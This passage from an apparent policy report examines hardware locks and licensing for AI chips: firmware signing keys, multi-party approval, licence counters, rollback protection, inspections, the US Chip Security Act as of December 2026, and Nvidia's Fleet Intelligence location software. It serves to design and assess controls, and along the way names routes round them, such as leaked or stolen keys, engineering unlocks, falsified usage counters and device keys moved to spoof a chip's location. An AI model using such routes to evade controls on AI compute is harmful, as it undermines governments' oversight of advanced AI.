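The regulators could reduce this risk by using different suppliers and making their keys separately. Their governments would also have to use separate secure facilities, even if sharing one would save money.

Protecting the regulators' keys leaves the manufacturer's key as the weak point. If that key also has an independent 5% chance of leaking, a lock with one regulator's key has a 9.8% chance of losing at least one of the two. Requiring keys from two of three regulators lowers the risk only to 5.7%. Also requiring two of three separate keys to sign firmware would lower it to about 1.4%. The chip's permanent start-up code would then have to check two signatures, which would probably require a new chip.

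Requiring several signatures also does not stop a faulty build that every signer approves. If Nvidia had needed two outside signatures for driver 470.05, it would probably have received them, because the driver came from Nvidia and worked normally. Extra signers would protect better against a recruited employee, but only if they examined the code or rebuilt the firmware from source and compared the result with the build they were asked to sign.

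Some proposals, including FlexHEG, would let a group of governments jointly approve large training runs or operating licences. No government has tried anything like this with AI. Ansari rates joint control of training runs as speculative because there is no prototype and nobody has settled who would sign, how they would manage the keys, or what would happen if one of them did not respond. The cryptography is ordinary, so most of the remaining work is organisational.

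### Protecting the keys

Hardware security modules would probably have prevented the Clevo leak and made it much harder to steal MSI's keys. They would not have prevented the release of driver 470.05, because Nvidia never lost control of its key.

A module is easier to use safely for firmware than for licences. A manufacturer may sign firmware only a few times a year, so two people can review each release. A regulator issuing week-long licences for 100,000 chips would have to sign one about every six seconds. No official could check each one, so a computer would have to request the signatures automatically. An intruder who controlled that computer could obtain genuine licences without stealing the key.

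Longer licences would mean fewer signatures, but they would also let chips run longer after the regulator decided to stop them. Petrie notes that owners could also stockpile licences to keep working through a halt. The proposed solution is to make owners show they have used their old licences before they receive new ones.

### Limiting unlocks and development units

Petrie ties every licence to one chip's ID so that an owner can't copy it to thousands of other chips. An engineering unlock needs the same limit and should expire after a short time. Microsoft's supplemental policy and the leaked Qualcomm programmers weren't tied to individual devices.

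None of the proposals sets such a rule for unlocks. A manufacturer that used OpenTitan, as the FlexHEG designers suggest, would get part of it, because OpenTitan uses a separate repair token for each chip. Some proposals would meter usage with counters that already track a chip's work. Ansari also warns that these counters are accessible through firmware interfaces because their makers intended them for debugging. Someone could therefore use an engineering tool to falsify the meter.

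Development units need different keys from retail chips, as in OpenTitan. Ansari discusses a registry that would track each advanced chip from factory to destruction. If the registry included engineering samples, a regulator could notice when one disappeared, although the registry could not prevent the theft.

### Blocking old firmware and checking new releases

Rollback protection would have stopped repair tools from installing old, vulnerable software on the PSP and the Nexus 6. Offline licensing needs this protection from the start, because an AI chip already on sale can run earlier firmware with no licence check. Petrie proposes that the manufacturer raise the version counter in new chips at the factory and ask existing owners to raise it when they install the new firmware. The chip could then sign a report of the counter's value with its device key, so the regulator wouldn't have to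 rely on the owner's word.

Petrie proposes recording licences in some of a chip's unused fuse bits, but estimates that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of these. If each week-long licence used one bit, 100 bits would last less than two years. Petrie suggests giving each licence a larger allowance, or having the chip request a fresh authorisation each time it starts.

A regulator could also make owners update, which Nvidia could not do with miners, by refusing new licences to any chip that had not installed a correction. The chip would soon stop working. But this works only on owners who still need the regulator's licences. Someone with a build that never checks for licences, or with the regulator's private key, could ignore it.

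Manufacturers therefore need to catch bad builds before release. Petrie recommends testing each version for vulnerabilities and having outside auditors and researchers attack the design, because a manufacturer may put low cost and convenience ahead of security. A reward programme could pay people who report flaws privately. These measures mainly target programming bugs, but driver 470.05 shows that a simpler test is also needed. Before signing a build, someone should load the exact file that customers will receive onto an ordinary retail chip, let its licence run out and confirm that it stops. A similar inspection of finished units would have caught the servers that Lenovo left in manufacturing mode.

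An insider could write firmware that passes this test and removes the limit only after receiving a secret command. A reviewer would have to read the code to find this backdoor, and the manufacturer would have to make sure that it signed the same code it had reviewed.

### Whether data centres make a difference

Supporters of these locks can argue that consoles and phones are poor comparisons. High-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, according to O'Gara and colleagues, and relatively few organisations buy them in large numbers. Petrie proposes unannounced inspections to look for tampering and missing chips. An owner who modified thousands of chips would have to hide the work from inspectors and staff, while a console owner could work unobserved at home.

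Inspections can also compensate for weak protection. Ansari argues that a lock doesn't have to be impossible to defeat. Defeating it should cost companies and other groups more than complying, and an attack by a state should leave evidence that inspectors can find later, an approach borrowed from nuclear inspections.

A leak makes both standards harder to meet. Loading firmware with a stolen key costs little and leaves the case intact, so an inspector looking for drill marks would see nothing wrong. The inspector would need to measure the firmware independently or compare the chip's recorded use with its licences. Inspectors also cannot visit smuggled chips in a data centre they don't know about, and those are the chips it is most important for the lock to stop.

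The other objection is that the attacker may be a government. A state can pay an employee far more than a console pirate could, threaten the employee's relatives, or break into a supplier and wait for years. A court order like the one that stopped Atari would not deter a government. A state would also have good reason to keep a stolen key secret, so the manufacturer might never learn that the key needed replacing.

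Which consideration matters more depends on the lock's purpose. For a cloud company in a friendly country that wants to keep buying chips, inspections and the threat of losing supply probably matter more than the lock itself. For smuggled chips under a hostile government's protection, the lock has to work alone, and a single leaked firmware key could unlock all of them. The small number of chips does not help much in that case, because getting a key leaked takes about as much effort whether it unlocks a thousand chips or a million.

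### US legislation in December 2026

The Chip Security Act, the bill closest to becoming law, concerns where chips are, not whether they have a licence to run. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former chip designer, introduced it with the Republican Bill Huizenga in May 2025. Fortune (2025) describes it as requiring "security mechanisms" to detect smuggling. Foster told Reuters that he wanted rules both for tracking chips and for preventing unlicensed ones from starting.

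Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026. Under that text, the mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including periodic audits at the customer's site. The Commerce Department would have to require one for exported chips within a year of the law taking effect, as far as practicable and using techniques feasible at that date. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that owners could move smuggled chips before a scheduled audit. The criticism is fair, because "periodic" audits need not be unannounced.

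A national-security scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave the chip bills new momentum in November, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, supported the bills for the first time on 3 December. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) says Scott's approval was the last that congressional leaders needed to add three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

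The package includes the Chip Security Act, a ban of at least 18 months on selling Nvidia Blackwell-class chips to China, and restrictions on chipmaking equipment. As of 4 December, it had no final text and was not yet law. Marketplace reported that an advocate for the bills had given at least a couple of the measures up to a 65% chance of passing.

### Nvidia's objections and its location software

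Nvidia opposed mandatory location tracking before the March committee vote, according to Tom's Hardware. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Foster, Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

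Nvidia had a commercial reason to be cautious, because customers who believe a foreign government can locate or disable their chips may buy from someone else. According to Fortune, Chinese regulators summoned the company in the summer of 2025 over possible security risks in its chips and cited American calls for tracking.

Nvidia nevertheless built its own location software, Fleet Intelligence. The company told Tom's Hardware that it was a software agent customers install to monitor the health and inventory of their chips. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reports that the software was optional and used the chips' confidential computing features, which protect data and code while the chip is working.

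On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require its Fleet Intelligence software at "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, outside the United States. It gave no start date, according to *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026). *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software already monitored more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Nvidia also promised to keep checking customers' sites and asked Congress to provide a legal basis for new rules on remote access to chips. The Voltgrid News article cites an estimate from the research centre CSET that the software locates chips to within about 20 miles at best, which is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not always Malaysia from Singapore.

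Chips can run without Fleet Intelligence, so it is not a hardware lock. But a lock could use the same kind of information. Ansari describes a proposal for "region locking", which would disable a chip that could not prove its location.

Trusted servers can locate a chip by sending it a challenge and timing the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 km away. The method relies on the device key that signs the reply. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an owner who extracted this key could put it in another chip, which would answer from an approved country while the original operated elsewhere.

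The proposals for restricted AI chips conclude that owners must not be able to read the key. But a factory that kept copies of the keys could leak them without anyone opening a chip, as happened with some Android attestation keys. An approach like Google's Remote Key Provisioning, in which each device generates its own key, would prevent that leak in AI chips too.
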